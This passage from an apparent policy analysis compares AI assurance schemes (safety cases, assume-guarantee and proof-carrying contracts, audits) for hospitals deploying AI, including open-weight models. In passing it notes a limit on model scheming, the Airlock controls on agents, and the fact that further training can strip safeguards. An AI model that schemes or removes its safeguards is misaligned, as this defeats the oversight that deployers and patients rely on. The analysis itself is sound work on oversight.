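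Before signing, the parties would record who is responsible for each remaining assumption, what evidence supports it and what will happen if it fails. If the payment company later changed its rules, they could find the contracts that relied on the old ones. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that a promise to pay for a failure is not evidence that the failure won't happen. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier for test results as well as a guarantee.

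The method suits limits that people can state exactly, such as a budget or a list of approved recipients. It could stop a triage assistant from opening children's records, but not from misjudging a heart attack. For matters of judgement, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its verdict. They then need evidence that the expert is reliable, which is the same problem they had with the original system. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested how well their method works in practice.

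### When the deployer lacks information

The proposals require different information from the deployer. Under affirmative safety, the regulator holds the developer's evidence, and a hospital deploying the model may learn only that it passed. Component safety cases would give the hospital the missing information, but only if developers supplied them. Assume-guarantee contracts specify exactly which facts a deployer needs, but do not help it get them.

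A deployer can use deVadoss's audit without knowing anything about the model's training, because the audit measures failures directly. This works for a 5% failure rate, but showing that a system meets RobotCorp's limit on scheming (1 in 40,000 over three months) would take about 30,000 years of operation without harm. Proof-carrying contracts don't require information about the model either, but they do require detailed knowledge of the tools and services it uses.

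If a developer withholds a fact, the deployer should assume the worst, as RobotCorp did, and either add controls or not use the system for that purpose. This is safe but wasteful, because thousands of customers may each have to protect themselves against something the developer could rule out once. Requiring developers to share what they know about their models with customers in high-risk fields, as the EU's amended rules begin to do, would reduce this duplicated work.

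### When the conditions are too narrow

A developer can make almost any claim true by adding enough conditions. A developer who says "The assistant is safe if a doctor checks every answer and corrects every mistake" has promised nothing, because any assistant would be safe under that condition. Similarly, no system can violate an assume-guarantee contract whose assumption never holds.

Conditions that are each reasonable can also exclude most customers when combined. If a safety case has 20 conditions and each hospital has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, only about 36% of hospitals will meet them all.

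Requirements can be too strict for reasons other than avoiding blame. Damera and colleagues deliberately tightened theirs so that the robot's controller could follow them using only what it could observe. When they assumed slower sensors, all 288 designs in that test failed the requirements, although 12 were safe.

Affirmative safety deals with this problem best, because the developer has to show that its real deployment practices keep the risk low, and it can't show that with a condition that customers ignore. A component safety case at least makes narrow conditions visible, so customers can compare suppliers. Under a proof-carrying contract, a customer can refuse to sign, but a small hospital has little bargaining power against a large AI company.

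deVadoss's penalty for misdeclared use could fall on the wrong party, because the deployer may have copied an unrealistic declaration from the supplier's instructions. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to name at least one ordinary deployment that meets all its conditions, with evidence. If the developer could not find one, the regulator should treat the claim as unproven.

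### When nobody supports the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and keep using it after its developer has lost interest or closed down. The deployer has the advantage that nobody can change its copy without its knowledge, but no supplier has to investigate new weaknesses, update the safety case or answer for a broken guarantee.

A component safety case could still cover the original weights if the developer published it with the model. It would need an expiry date, because new attacks and better tools could make it wrong. It would not cover a version that someone had trained further, because a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. Anyone who makes such a version for others to use should take on the developer's duty to prove claims about it.

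deVadoss's audit also works for open models, but his penalty may not. If a hospital runs the model on its own computers, there is no platform to record how staff really use it, so an inspector would have to examine the hospital's logs. Proof-carrying contracts cope better, because the Airlock applies the same limits to any agent and does not depend on the developer. Someone still has to maintain the Airlock and its tools, and a hospital without the staff to do so would have to pay another company.

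These arrangements all rely on a deployer who wants to comply. Someone who downloads a model to plan an attack will not write a safety case or run the model inside an Airlock. For that kind of misuse, only the developer can supply the proof, and it must do so before releasing the weights. It would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after further training, because it cannot rely on safeguards that users can remove.
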